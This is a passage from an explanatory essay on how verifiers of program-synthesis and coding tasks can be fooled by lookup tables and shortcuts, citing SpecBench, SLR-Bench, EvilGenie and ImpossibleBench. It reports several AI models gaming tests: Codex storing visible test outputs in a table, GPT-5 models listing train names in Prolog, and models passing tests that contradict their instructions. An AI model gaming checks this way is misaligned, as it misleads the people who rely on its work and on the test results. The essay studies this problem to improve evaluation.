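Storing all ten lists would take 182 characters, while the rule would still take 47. The criterion also gives sensible results for plurals. Storing "children" takes a few characters, but dropping the rule about "s" would mean storing the plural of every regular noun.

How a program grows as pairs are added can expose an enumeration even when the program stores no outputs as such. For any n points with different inputs, a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through them all. The pairs 1 → 1, 2 → 2, 3 → 4 and 4 → 8 suggest doubling, which gives 16 for 5, but the cubic through the same points gives 15. The cubic looks like ordinary algebra, but the polynomial would typically need one more coefficient for each new pair, so it grows much as a table does.

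With very few examples, the shortest program that fits them is the wrong one. After the pair [0] → 2, the shortest program is `return 2`. The second pair, [1, 2, 3] → 4, still fits a program that returns the length of the list plus one, but the third pair rules that program out. Even with all five shown pairs, the first-digit program is shorter than the rule (34 characters versus 47). A sixth pair, [1, 1, 1] → 9, would rule out the first-digit program.

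When the true rule is complicated, the same difficulty persists through more examples. Suppose the reference program replaced each of 100 numbers with an arbitrary value instead of 5. The correct program would need to store 100 values, so a table of five examples would be much shorter. The shortest program would be wrong, but no other criterion could recover the right one either, because the five pairs would not contain enough information.

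A program's length also depends on its language, as Goodman's argument about vocabulary suggests. Translating programs from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed length, because each translation can include an interpreter for the original language. That added length hardly matters with a million examples, but with five it can exceed the difference in length between a rule and a table. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every set of data, so in practice people compare the programs they have.

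Comparing a program's length with that of the reference program is not a reliable way to identify a lookup table. In *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, Chen, Song and Tian (2021) trained a model to write short C programs from five input-output pairs, using randomly generated reference programs. These often contained redundant statements, and the model's answers tended to be more concise. An answer shorter than the reference is therefore not by itself a sign of a shortcut, and a lookup table could well be shorter than a reference with many redundant statements.

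Another case in the same paper is harder to interpret. Karel is a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. The randomly generated problems in one Karel dataset often involve loops and conditions, but Chen and colleagues found that programs with neither could solve nearly half of them. They conclude that random programs tend to be needlessly complicated. Another possibility is that each problem had too few pairs, with only five shown and one held out. If a condition never changes the robot's path on those six grids, a program without it passes but may fail on a seventh.

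Measures of complexity other than length can miss lookup tables. Zhao and colleagues scored programs for cognitive complexity, which rises with branching and nesting, and found that the solver's induction answers scored 0.27 lower on average than the reference programs. They take this to mean that the solver writes more efficient code. But a table written as a dictionary has no branches or nesting, so it would also score low.

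### How a message narrows the choice

A good message from the proposer rules out candidates that the pairs leave open. For the earlier Boolean function with 5 of 16 rows shown, a message might add that the order of the bits doesn't matter. The output then depends only on how many of the four bits are ones, from 0 to 4, so only 2⁵ = 32 of the 65,536 functions fit the message.

Five rows are now enough to determine the function if they include one row for each number of ones, such as 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. But the row 0000 and the four rows with a single one give the output for only two of the five numbers, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible functions. So how much a message helps depends on which examples accompany it.

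The message in the digit-replacement task describes the function only as taking a list of integers and returning a single integer. Every program in the comparison above fits that description, so the message rules out none of them. The examples don't make up for this. The prompt calls for the proposer to write inputs that cover the function's whole input space, of which the test subject will see "a subset". Two of the ten inputs are lists with repeated digits, but both are in the held-out half, so a solver who saw only the first five pairs had no evidence about repeats.

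A more useful message would have been: "Each digit has a fixed value, and the function adds up the values of all the digits, counting repeats." This excludes the stored lists, the constant, the program that counts each digit once and the one that uses only the first digit. The solver would still have to find the five values, and the shown pairs are just enough for that. If the message also listed the values, the solver would only have to write the code.

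Even a precise message constrains only which program the solver chooses, because the verifier compares outputs and never uses the message. A program that contradicts the message still passes if it gets the graded pairs right. An ambiguous message can also mislead a careful solver. "Add up the values of the digits that appear in the list" could mean that repeats count or that they don't. Here, a solver who assumed that repeats don't count would match all five shown pairs but fail on [1, 1, 1].

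## How much protection do held-out inputs give?

A verifier can catch many lookup-table programs by running them on inputs that the solver never saw. The chance that a wrong program gets through depends mostly on how often it is wrong. Let e be the share of all inputs on which its output differs from the reference program's. One random input misses the fault with probability 1 − e, so k independent random inputs all miss it with probability

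(1 − e)ᵏ

| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Passes 1 input | Passes 5 | Passes 10 | Passes 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 1% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | almost never |
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | almost never |

Five held-out inputs protect well against a plain lookup table, which is wrong on nearly every new input, but poorly against a rule that leaves out one special case. To have a 99% chance of catching a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs, a verifier needs 90 inputs. If the program is wrong on 1%, the verifier needs 459.

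Some datasets hold out much less. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) held out only one input-output pair for each Karel robot problem. A program that is wrong on a fifth of all grids has an 80% chance of passing that pair.

The table gives the chance that a wrong program passes, not the chance that a passing program is wrong. Suppose solvers submit 100 programs, of which 10 are right and 90 each give wrong answers on a fifth of all inputs. With five held-out inputs, all 10 right programs and about 30 of the wrong ones pass. About three quarters of the passing programs are then wrong, even though the check has removed two thirds of the wrong programs.

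### Why the shown pairs count for less

The same calculation doesn't apply to the shown pairs, because the solver picks its program to fit them. If a solver tries enough candidates, a wrong one will eventually fit by luck. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues worked out how many shown pairs are needed to offset this risk in *Occam's Razor* (1987).

Suppose that the solver chooses from N candidate programs, and that nobody adjusted this list after seeing the pairs. A candidate that is wrong on at least a share e of inputs fits m random pairs with probability at most (1 − e)ᵐ. The chance that any such candidate fits is therefore at most N(1 − e)ᵐ. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

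m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / e

With e at 5% and δ at 1%, a million candidates require 369 shown pairs. If the candidates are all the strings of 47 printable characters, the length of the digit-replacement rule in the last section, the number rises to 4,373. That larger number is a worst case, because most of those strings are not programs and a solver who tries plausible rules first has far fewer candidates to consider. But five shown pairs are still far too few on their own.

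The bound also gives a reason to prefer short programs. There are few of them, so ln N is small, and one that fits many pairs is unlikely to do so by luck. This reasoning doesn't apply to a lookup table, because the table grows with the data. If each stored output is a single bit, every new pair doubles the number of possible tables and adds 0.69 to ln N. With e at 5%, each new pair therefore raises the number of pairs required by about 14, so there are never enough pairs to meet the requirement.

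Held-out inputs avoid the ln N term because the verifier tests the program on them only after the solver has chosen it. This advantage ends once anyone uses the results to choose another program.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula ignores how a program gets its outputs right. If a function returns "no" for 90% of inputs, a program that always returns "no" has an error rate of only 10%, so it passes five random checks 59% of the time. A verifier can reject this program by including both outputs in the held-out pairs. Chen and colleagues instead discard reference programs that return a constant or return their input unchanged.

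However, a program can compute some answers and return a constant for the rest. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for detecting cheating by coding models, describes programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed value, such as 0, for large ones. These programs give more than one output, so a check that only requires outputs to vary would not catch them.

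Repeated inputs weaken the test too. Take a Boolean function of four bits, with 5 of its 16 rows shown and 5 held-out rows drawn at random from all 16. On average, about 1.6 of the held-out rows repeat shown rows, and a lookup table gets those right. If its default is right half the time on the others, it passes each check with probability 5/16 + 11/32, or about 66%. It passes all five 12% of the time, compared with 3.1% if every held-out row is new.

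Inputs can also be too similar without being identical. In the digit-replacement task, for example, none of the five shown lists repeated a digit. In the extreme case, a program passes either all five inputs or none, so five inputs give no more protection than one. A program that is wrong on a fifth of inputs then has an 80% chance of passing, compared with 33% if the five inputs were independent.

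Random inputs seldom include edge cases. Of the 781 lists of at most four digits from 0 to 4, only one is empty. Ninety random draws have an 11% chance of including it, so a program that crashes on the empty list will usually pass. A tester who suspects this can add the empty list. For each program in the Karel dataset, Bunel and colleagues sampled many grids and kept six that together reach every condition in the program. But the solver is shown five of the six, so the held-out one may not reach the condition that the solver got wrong.

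Hand-picked inputs can find more faults than random ones, but they do not measure e. A program that passes 90 edge cases has passed a demanding test, but the result does not show how often it would fail in ordinary use.

### Should a nearly right program earn something?

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a program must get every held-out input right to earn the reward. With partial credit, it earns the fraction it gets right, which averages 1 − e, where e is its error rate on held-out inputs. Adding held-out inputs makes partial credit a more precise measure of e but doesn't lower a bad program's average reward.

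A lookup table with a good default answer can score well on held-out inputs, especially with partial credit. If the default is right for 90% of new inputs, the table averages 0.9 with partial credit and 0.59 with all-or-nothing scoring on five inputs. If the default is right half the time, the averages are 0.5 and 0.03. In the second case, finding the real rule would add 0.5 to the reward under partial credit and 0.97 under all-or-nothing scoring.

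Partial credit can also make tables more common in training. If a model's answers average 0.3, a table that scores 0.5 is better than average, so the update makes it more likely. With all-or-nothing scoring, a table that misses one output gets the same score as any other well-formed wrong program, so training doesn't favour it over them.

The argument for partial credit is that a weak model may never get every output right on a hard task. If all its attempts score zero, the scores don't show which came closest. A program that fails only on the empty list would score the same as one that returns random numbers.

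One compromise is to reward only results better than the best constant answer. If a program gets a fraction s right and the best constant gets d right, the reward could be (s − d)/(1 − d). The best constant then scores zero and a perfect program scores 1. This removes the benefit of a good default, but it would still reward a shortcut that beats the constant, such as brute force on small inputs.

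Bunel and colleagues used all-or-nothing scoring, with a reward of 1 for a program that matched all six pairs and 0 for any other.

### How a hidden set wears out

A model can learn from hidden inputs without ever seeing them, because a pass or fail already reveals something about them. A program with an error rate of 50% passes five held-out inputs 3.1% of the time. If a model submits eight such programs, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

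1 − (1 − 0.031)⁸ ≈ 22%

After 100 programs it is 96%. This is the ln N term again, with the submitted programs as the candidates.

Hidden inputs give less protection if they stay the same each time a task is repeated. Suppose that one of the eight wrong programs passes and training makes the model more likely to write it. When the task returns, the program again has only a 3.1% chance of passing if the hidden inputs are new, but it is certain to pass if they are the same, and training then reinforces it further with each repeat. This can happen without the model ever seeing the inputs, because training has selected a program that happens to give correct answers on them.

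Absolute Zero Reasoner continually writes new tasks, which limits this problem. But when a batch has too few valid new tasks, Zhao and colleagues fill it with earlier ones, and a repeated induction task comes with the same stored pairs. Even new inputs can follow a pattern. If they are always short lists of small numbers, a model can learn to write programs that work only on such lists, so it also matters who chooses the inputs.

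Partial credit makes a hidden set lose its protection in fewer attempts because each score gives the solver more information. Suppose a solver has learned which five inputs are hidden but not their yes-or-no outputs. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it may need 32 attempts to get all five right. With partial credit, it can answer "no" to everything, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises. After five attempts it knows all five outputs, and it gets full marks on the sixth.

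In the Karel experiments, Bunel and colleagues included the held-out pair in the reward, so it was no longer an independent check on the training problems. They therefore measured success on separate problems. Their best model trained by reinforcement learning matched all six pairs on 77.1% of these problems with its first answer, compared with 71.9% for a model trained to imitate reference programs, but its answers were less often identical to the reference program (32.2% versus 39.9%). Many of the answers that differed are presumably correct alternatives, but a single held-out pair can't confirm that.

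*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study that tracked a fixed score over many rounds of improvement. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) each had 100 steps to speed up 43 pieces of GPU code. The models could see a public score, which measured the code's speed in isolation, but not a private score, which measured how fast a complete model trained with the code in place. At step 10, the share of tasks where the public score improved was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share where the private score improved. At step 100, the gap was 57.8 points.

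Some of this growth may occur only because there is little public improvement to compare at the start. The private score also measured a harder use of the code, not just more of the same tests. But what each score measured did not change between step 10 and step 100, so the later public gains were a worse guide to private gains.

A tester can slow the loss of protection that comes from reusing hidden inputs by drawing new ones each time a task repeats. The tester still needs a final set that nobody consults during training, because choosing the best of many trained models by their hidden scores also weakens the hidden set's protection.

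### Repaired programs that only pass their tests

Researchers in automatic program repair ran into this problem before language models wrote much code. A repair tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It tries many small changes and accepts one that makes every test pass. The same tests guide the search and determine whether it has succeeded.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for three such tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches did not produce the right outputs even for the tests, which the original evaluations had missed because of errors. Qi and colleagues also found that the overwhelming majority of the patches the tools had accepted were wrong and amounted to deleting part of the program.

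A patch that deletes functionality can pass a test suite that checks that a feature doesn't crash but not that it does its job. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only deletes functionality, to show how little was needed to pass. Kali produced at least as many passing patches as each of the three earlier tools, and more correct ones. Some of its patches were correct because deleting code is sometimes the right repair.

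Gabor and colleagues describe an even simpler case involving GenProg. The tool had to repair a program that sorted a list, but the verifier checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's version returned an empty list. More hidden inputs would not have helped, because an empty list is always in order. The verifier needed to compare the output with the input.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, argued that an evaluation cannot separate correct patches from overfitted ones if it uses the tests that guided the repair, so they judged patches with an independent set of tests. They found that the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them when a program already passed most of its tests. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the novices. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse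 Than the Disease?*, studied the same question for repairs by language models.

Adding tests is easier in an execution-graded task than in ordinary program repair. The builder of an induction task can run the reference program to get the right output for a new input, while someone repairing a faulty program may not know what that output should be.

EvalPlus applied the same idea to HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write Python functions from short descriptions. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) generated new inputs automatically and used reference solutions to get the correct outputs. Their version had about 80 times as many tests as the original and reduced measured success rates by up to 28.9%. The functions were unchanged, so many wrong programs had passed the original tests.

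One of their examples is a function that should return the elements common to two lists, in order and without repeats. ChatGPT's version sorted the common elements correctly but then converted them to a set and back to a list:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The last line can undo the sorting, because a Python set doesn't keep its elements in order. Given [6, 8, 1] as both arguments, the function returns [8, 1, 6] in the standard version of Python. Yet it passed the original HumanEval tests, since many sets of numbers happen to come out in order.

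### Visible and hidden tests for recent coding models

Gabor and colleagues measured the problem on 154 hard programming-contest questions. They removed a random 30% of each question's tests, up to 10, and did not tell the models about them. The models could read and run the remaining tests while they worked. For 145 of the questions, the tests matched the problem statement and accepted every valid answer.

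On those 145 questions, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 passed all the visible tests 70 times, judging by the published percentages. Sixty-four of the 70 programs also passed every hidden test. Of the six that failed, two were genuine attempts, one stored answers, and three used a shortcut without solving the general problem. Three more shortcut programs passed the hidden tests because the tests for one question covered its inputs poorly. The hidden tests therefore caught four of the seven programs that stored answers or used shortcuts, and also flagged two genuine attempts.

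The other two systems produced fewer such cases. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 wrote two programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. One was an honest attempt and the other used stored answers. Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one, which was an honest attempt. Across the three systems, four of the nine such programs were honest attempts, and each of those failed only one hidden test because it was too slow or missed an edge case. These numbers are small and come from 2025 models, but they show that a program can fail hidden tests without using stored answers.

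Anthropic has used hidden tests on its own set of coding tasks that invite cheating. According to Gabor and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 failed them 1% of the time. Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether the 5% was out of all tasks or only those where the model had passed the visible tests, and Anthropic has not released the tasks.

*SpecBench* finds much larger gaps on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each one, a model receives a written specification and visible tests that check features separately. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, while a hidden test asks for both in one query. The measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one:

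Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden)

The systems tested included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. Nearly all passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between visible and hidden pass rates. For each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 points. Some short tasks still had large gaps and some long ones had small gaps, so size explained only part of the variation.

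One of the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from a lookup table. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the model kept the table because it had the best visible score.

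Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, reasoning that a program that follows the specification should pass both sets. But on inspection, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a model had written features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. That fault is serious, but it could be an ordinary mistake.

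Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, reject this way of counting. They show a model up to three tests for each problem and hide the rest. To identify cheating, they look for copied test values or outputs written directly into the code, rather than treating a failure on the hidden tests as proof by itself. The distinction matters for a claim about why a model failed, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a program works.

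*SpecBench* also tested whether more visible tests would narrow the gap. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other tasks. More search did not reliably close the gap. These models had a specification and often dozens of visible tests, so the sizes of the gaps don't apply to induction tasks with five shown pairs.

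### Inputs that nobody drew

Held-out inputs, however many there are, test a program only on the range they are drawn from. The `common` function above returns its results in the right order whenever the numbers lie between 0 and 7, because of how Python stores small whole numbers in a set. If a tester draws every number from that range, the function passes no matter how many tests are run. The formula (1 − e)ᵏ still holds, but e is zero on those inputs.

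A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows the same thing on a larger scale. It passes all of a standard suite of more than 900 C programs but scored 83.3% on the hidden *SpecBench* tests. Nearly all its failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as those that call a function with too many arguments or use `break` outside any loop. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so adding more of them would not have exposed the fault.

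The 83.3% pass rate probably overstates how well the compiler does on unseen tests, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite that guided its development. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the rest.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that this limit is inherent in the problem. Without a complete specification, tests are only a partial standard of correctness, so better test suites reduce overfitting but don't eliminate it. Searching for inputs on which two programs disagree can extend the range of inputs tested, but the search also needs limits.

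It isn't always clear whether a program should work outside the tested range. A function that adds up a list by calling itself on the rest of the list gives the right answer for 20 numbers but crashes on a few thousand, because Python limits how deeply calls can nest. If every pair in an induction task has a short list, the shown and held-out pairs don't determine whether that crash is a mistake.

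## Do trained models list the examples instead of finding the rule?

Some trained models do list the examples, at least on one family of tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. The small model GPT-5 nano listed examples instead of giving a rule on nearly three quarters of the hardest puzzles. Most of the other models did so rarely or never.

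In each puzzle, the model reads a set of facts about trains and their cars, such as a car's colour, length and type of wall. Some of the trains are eastbound and the rest are westbound. The model must write the shortest rule that separates the two groups. It writes the rule in Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of facts and rules:

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
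```

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red.

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. A generator picks a hidden rule, creates trains, and uses the rule to decide which way each train goes. It stops when equal numbers of trains go each way. The 1,000 test puzzles fall into four tiers of 250. The easiest puzzles have one single-car train in each direction. The hardest tier's puzzles have 24 to 32 trains with five or six cars each, and most of their rules have four or five conditions.

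The verifier accepts any answer that classifies every eastbound train as eastbound and no westbound train as eastbound. The check is extensional, so the form of the rule doesn't matter. Unlike the induction tasks in *Absolute Zero*, these puzzles have no held-out cases, so the verifier grades the answer on the same trains the model saw. Because Prolog also treats anything it can't prove as false, a model can pass any puzzle by naming only the eastbound trains.

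### Checking the same answer twice

Helff and colleagues' method for catching such answers is called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. It has four steps:

1. The model writes one answer to the original puzzle.
2. The verifier runs the answer on the original trains.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name. It leaves the colours, lengths and other attributes alone, and each car stays with its train.
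4. The verifier runs the same answer on the renamed trains.

An answer that passes step 2 and fails step 4 counts as a shortcut. The rule about red cars passes both steps because it doesn't name any train or car. An answer that mentions `train0` fails the isomorphic check in step 4 because no train has that name any more. The method needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

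GPT-5 mini gave a blatant example, which Helff and colleagues print in shortened form:

```prolog
eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1). ... eastbound(train9).
```

GPT-5 gave a disguised one:

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1) ; ... ; has_car(T, car10_1).
```

The semicolons mean "or". The car `car0_1` belongs only to `train0`, so "has the car `car0_1`" is another way to write "is `train0`". Both answers are lookup-table programs, although the second looks like a rule.

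Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to conceal shortcuts as well as use them. A simpler explanation for this case is the required format. The prompt printed in *SLR* asks for a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`, so a model that lists examples in that format would write something very similar. Neither answer fully follows the instructions, because the prompt also asks for as few conditions as possible.

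### Results in the hardest tier

| Model | Passed both checks | Shortcuts out of 250 | Pass rate with the extensional check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The last column adds the shortcuts to the answers that passed both checks. With only the extensional check, GPT-5 nano would have ranked well above GPT-5, even though about 96% of GPT-5 nano's passing answers were shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 produced few shortcuts, but more shortcuts than real rules.

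GPT-5 nano scores only 2% in this tier on the leaderboard in *SLR*. The run cost the same to the cent, so the answers were probably the same, and the judge behind that leaderboard can't have accepted the lists. SLR-Bench now supplies both kinds of verifier, according to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a web page where anyone can submit an answer to both checks.

Shortcuts were much more common on difficult puzzles. Across all the models they tested, Helff and colleagues counted 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 498, so the totals mostly reflect one model. But GPT-5 mini at high effort showed the same pattern, with 1 shortcut in the easier levels and 82 in the harder ones.

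Shortcuts also increased when GPT-5 mini reasoned more. It gave none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high (the sum of the figures in the paper's table; the text gives 84). Helff and colleagues suggest that a model may use some of its extra reasoning time to find weaknesses in the verifier. The extra reasoning also produced many more real rules, as accuracy in the hardest tier rose from 8% to 44%.

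### Is RLVR the cause?

Every model that gave shortcuts in the paper was trained with RLVR, or probably was, and no model trained without RLVR gave any. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to RLVR-trained models. Uncertainty about training weakens the comparison, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the OpenAI models, and the paper marks their entries as presumed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also differ from GPT-5 nano in age, size and how much they reason before answering. Ministral is a reasoning model that the paper lists as trained without RLVR, but only about half of its answers were valid Prolog.

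The training of the OLMo models is public. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B were both trained with RLVR, and neither gave any shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, so RLVR doesn't always lead to listing. OLMo-3.1 32B was trained with RLVR for longer and gave 13 shortcuts, which Helff and colleagues take as evidence that continued training brings them out. That is plausible, but it is based on one pair of models, and OLMo-3.1 32B was also worse at the easiest puzzles (81% correct, compared with 99% for OLMo-3 32B).

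The research group has since tested many more models. AIML-TUDA's undated *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* covers 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort, and 30 of them gave no shortcuts. Those 30 include Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash also gave none, and it found real rules for 81% of the puzzles, about as many as GPT-5. The leaderboard doesn't list how each model was trained, but RLVR is now common for reasoning models, so at least one of these was very likely trained with it.

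OpenAI's models, including its open-weight GPT-OSS series, produced 1,111 (97%) of the 1,143 shortcuts on the leaderboard. Something specific to how OpenAI trained some of its models may matter more than RLVR in general. For example, OpenAI may have trained them on tasks that rewarded listing the examples, but there is no public evidence for or against this. The leaderboard has no Claude models, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic's training has a similar effect.

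The leaderboard also weakens the claim about reasoning effort:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |

All three models gave more shortcuts at medium effort than at low effort, but two of them gave fewer at high effort than at medium. A model that reasons for longer may be more likely to think of listing the trains, but also more likely to find the rule and not need the list.

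Each model answered each puzzle only once, so small differences between models mean little. A model that takes the shortcut on average once in 500 puzzles would have a 14% chance of never taking it in 1,000. But the difference between 184 shortcuts and none is too large to be due to chance.

### Two training runs with different verifiers

The best evidence that a verifier can cause shortcuts comes from a training experiment. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from before its RLVR stage, on SLR-Bench. The two runs differed only in whether the reward came from the extensional check or the isomorphic check. Each run lasted about 500 steps and took about 48 hours on 64 H100 processors.

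In both runs, the researchers recorded what the model's answers would have earned under each check, with a maximum of 10 points. In the extensional run, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept climbing while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the isomorphic run, the two rewards stayed together throughout.

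The share of shortcuts implied by a 3.5-point gap depends on the scoring. If each answer scored either 0 or 10, about 35% of the answers at the end were shortcuts. SLR-Bench also has a partial score, the fraction of trains an answer gets right. After renaming, a list of names would still get half of this score, because it would match no trains as eastbound and so be right about all the westbound ones. If the gap was measured with the partial score, about 70% of the answers were shortcuts.

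Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain mathematically how reward can rise without any improvement in correct answers. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of correct answers is only

p(1 − q)

Suppose p rises from 50% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has gone up by 20 points, but correct answers have fallen from 45% to 42%. In general, correct answers decline whenever

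p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

They also show how shortcuts can reinforce themselves. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which training would have to move the model's parameters to make correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely. The share q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term can't be negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. Once a model gives some shortcuts, they contribute more to each update and push the model towards giving others. The first term can strengthen or cancel this push. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour shortcuts over correct answers. The result assumes very small training steps and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

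This kind of process could explain the sharp change near step 250, although Helff and colleagues did not test for it. Moya and colleagues also prove that the record of training with one verifier looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. The run in this experiment would have looked successful to someone who saw only the extensional reward.

The experiment shows that rewarding lists of trains can teach a model to list trains, but not that GPT-5 nano learned to do so in the same way, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training included similar puzzles. The experiment also had only one run with each verifier, and Helff and colleagues say larger models may behave differently.

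### A list that survives renaming

Renaming catches answers that identify trains by name, but a model can also list trains by description. Suppose a puzzle has four trains with one car each:

| Train | Its car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| `train0` | red, short, with a railing | east |
| `train1` | blue, short, with a railing | west |
| `train2` | red, long, with a full wall | east |
| `train3` | green, long, with a full wall | west |

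The intended rule is that a train with a red car is eastbound. Instead, a model could copy out the full description of each eastbound train:

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red),
                car_len(C, short), has_wall(C, railing).
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red),
                car_len(C, long), has_wall(C, full).
```

This is as much a lookup table as a list of names is, because it has one entry for each eastbound train and the model could write it without finding what the trains have in common. But it contains no names, so renaming doesn't affect it.

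| Answer | Original trains | Renamed trains | New train with a red, short, full-walled car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about red cars | pass | pass | eastbound, which is right |
| List of names | pass | fail | not eastbound, which is wrong |
| List of descriptions | pass | pass | not eastbound, which is wrong |

In the hardest puzzles, describing every eastbound train in full would take about 960 conditions, compared with five in the intended rule. Of the 32 trains, 16 are eastbound, each with at least five cars, and describing a car can take up to 12 conditions.

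Partial descriptions can be enough, however, because the model only has to tell each eastbound train apart from the 16 westbound ones. The colours of the first five cars will usually do that. If the five possible colours are evenly spread, a given westbound train has the same colour sequence as a given eastbound train in only one of 3,125 cases. Sixteen entries with five colours each would then pass both checks on about 92% of puzzles. A program could also identify trains by their place in the list of facts, which would still work after renaming if the facts stayed in the same order.

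The isomorphic check uses no new trains, so it can't show whether a rule works beyond the ones in the puzzle. Some of the answers that Helff and colleagues count as genuine rules could be lists of train descriptions, or simple rules that fit these trains by luck. In the isomorphic training run, a list of descriptions would have earned both rewards, leaving no gap between them. So the run shows that the model did not learn to list trains by name, but it doesn't show that the model always looked for the intended rule. There is no evidence that any model writes lists of descriptions, and nobody appears to have counted them.

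Helff and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a single kind of puzzle. The trains in it have names that don't affect the answer, so they are easy to rename. The inputs of an induction task in Python are usually plain values such as [3, 4, 7, 2], which have no names to change, and changing the numbers would usually change the correct output.

### Programs that contradict their instructions

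For ordinary programs, the most direct measurements come from coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by changing the tests in existing ones. One task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. For the range from 10 to 20 and a divisor of 3, the right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A program that follows the instructions fails this test, so a program that passes every test must violate the instructions somewhere.

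There are two kinds of altered task. The "one-off" version gives a single test the wrong expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the tests also contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For tasks from SWE-bench, which are real faults in open-source software, Zhong and colleagues removed any altered task that the original repair or an empty one could pass. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming-contest problems, because it has no standard solutions.

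The models could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten attempts with feedback. They were told to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

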